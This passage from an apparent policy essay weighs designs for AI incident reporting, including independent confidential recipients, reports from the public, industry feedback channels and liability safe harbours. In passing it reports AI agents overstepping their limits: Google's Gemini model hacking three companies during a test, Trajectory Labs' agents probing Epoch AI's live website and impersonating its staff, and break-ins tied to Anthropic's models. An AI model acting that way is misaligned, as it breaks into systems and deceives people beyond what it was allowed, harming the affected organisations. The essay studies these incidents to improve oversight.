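Pilots' reports rose about tenfold when NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient. Engineers at AI companies might respond similarly to an independent recipient. But NASA's similar scheme for railway workers is a reason for caution. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some left because they thought it was ineffective.

Aviation had organisations that could vouch for the scheme, and the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions. The AI industry has almost no unions, so employees would have nobody independent to tell them that a promise of confidentiality was sound. Strong legal protection for all staff might partly make up for that, but the state laws do not yet provide it.

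Confidentiality does less for the company itself, because the state laws keep its reports from the public but not from the official who can sue it. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability and, like the National Academies committee, suggest separating the two. An independent body could receive reports of near misses in confidence, while the enforcer received reports of serious incidents. A company would still have to trust the independent body not to pass on what it learned.

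SAFE, a scheme proposed within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, would have developers report to the alliance that runs it. The vendor newsletter TinyFish notes that SAFE offers no independent recipient for reports and no legal protection for companies that disclose. The FAA's own scheme attracted few reports in 1975 even though it waived penalties, so SAFE seems unlikely to attract many.

#### More kinds of reporter

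In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. It argues that each kind misses events that another would catch. Voluntary reporting in health care left out incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare, and mandatory reporting collects only the events its rules define. CSET also recommends creating an independent board to investigate significant incidents and exploring ways to collect some of the data automatically.

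Several of the 2026 incidents support the argument for more reporters. Hugging Face noticed its own intruders, and outside researchers published the evidence about the German wiki. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed it when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Automated monitors also miss incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than the monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

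Extra reporters also make companies more willing to disclose incidents, because they raise the chance that a hidden incident will come out. In October 2026, agents being tested by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes their candour to each knowing that the other would publish. Neely concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open, but the explanation fits the economic model.

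Most people are unlikely to report to a government portal. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent and a government agency 10 percent. For AI, the equivalent of the retailer is the company whose app or service the person was using, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that build on a model. They also propose easier ways to report and clear rules on conflicts of interest. Gailmard and colleagues similarly propose collecting structured reports from developers and from the businesses and people who use their models. They stress that a system has to scale and fit existing government infrastructure, or more reports will only lengthen the queue.

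Victims also need to know whose model harmed them, and Hugging Face could not tell. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. Better tracing would probably increase reporting by outsiders more than another web form would.

None of these reporters would see an incident that stayed inside the company, apart from its employees and contractors.

#### Feedback

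Health workers in Uganda gave up reporting when they heard nothing back, and ASRS has always sent reporters a newsletter. These are reasons to expect feedback to increase reporting, but no trial has measured its effect. Developers would probably value a useful warning more than a letter of thanks. Irregular's faulty test set-up affected both Anthropic and Meta, and an alert about one case could have prompted Irregular's other customers to check. LawAI proposes letting California send such alerts confidentially to developers with the same weakness. GovAI would also require developers to plan how to fix a failure, have someone check that they fixed it, and share the lessons across the industry.

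Companies have begun to build their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for several channels that reinforce one another and get timely, usable information to the right people. An industry channel has an advantage, since engineers at rival companies can act on a technical warning faster than a state office can interpret it. Members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that rates AI companies on safety, found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. Without published counts, outsiders cannot tell how much members share.

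### Does aviation's record transfer to AI?

Sceptics doubt that any of this applies to a technology its makers understand poorly. An accident investigator can usually find out why an aircraft hit a mountain, and correcting a chart prevents a repeat. Wei and Heim acknowledge that a general-purpose model behaves probabilistically, so developers cannot simply patch it like a security hole. Anthropic published one explanation of its break-ins in July and withdrew it in September. Even the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers built on aviation's example of learning from failures, accepts that AI differs from aviation in important respects. On this view, a large archive of reports would not teach anyone how to prevent the failures it records.

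This objection is partly right. A company's first account of a model's motives may be wrong, which is a good reason to want independent investigation as well as reporting. But several of the causes in 2026 were ordinary. Irregular left a test connected to the internet, and OpenAI's staff saw warning signs that did not reach the managers who needed them. Engineers know how to fix both problems. A reporting system can also be useful before anybody understands why an incident happened, just as a drug regulator can warn doctors about a reaction without knowing how the drug causes it.

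The objection also affects some predictions more than others. ASRS depended on trust between pilots, unions and the FAA that AI companies may never have with a regulator, and Wei and Heim warn that the same closeness could lead to regulatory capture. The prediction that people leave out events that fall below a legal definition does not depend on trust or on how well anybody understands the technology, and neither does the prediction that searching records finds more than waiting for reports. Researchers saw such omissions in both hospitals and data-breach reports, which have little in common.

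### Would immunity protect companies that should pay?

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three ways to deal with harm from AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability, which compensates victims and deters carelessness. The carrot is immunity in return for safety measures such as audits and disclosure, and the net is compensation without proof of fault. Critics of immunity worry that a company could be careless, report the result and leave the victim uncompensated. Evidence from pollution law supports them, because sweeping immunity for companies that audited themselves led to more pollution.

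AI developers also face less liability than most companies. American computer-crime law requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta point out that this is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case and should test it. It also thinks Congress should extend the law to developers who recklessly cause a break-in. If companies face little risk of prosecution today, a broad immunity would mainly block lawsuits that victims could otherwise bring.

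Supporters of safe harbours can meet most of this objection by protecting the report instead of the event, which Reynard called use immunity. The protection could also exclude reckless conduct, concealment and any fault the company had not yet fixed, which would have ruled out Southwest's disclosure. No-fault compensation would also help, because victims would not need a company's admission to get paid.

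A developer holds nearly all the evidence about an incident, so an enforcer or plaintiff who cannot use its report may have nothing else to rely on. A safe harbour would therefore need to let courts and investigators obtain the underlying logs, and the law would have to stop companies from deleting them. A victim such as Hugging Face could then demand the records behind a developer's report, even though it could not quote the report in court.
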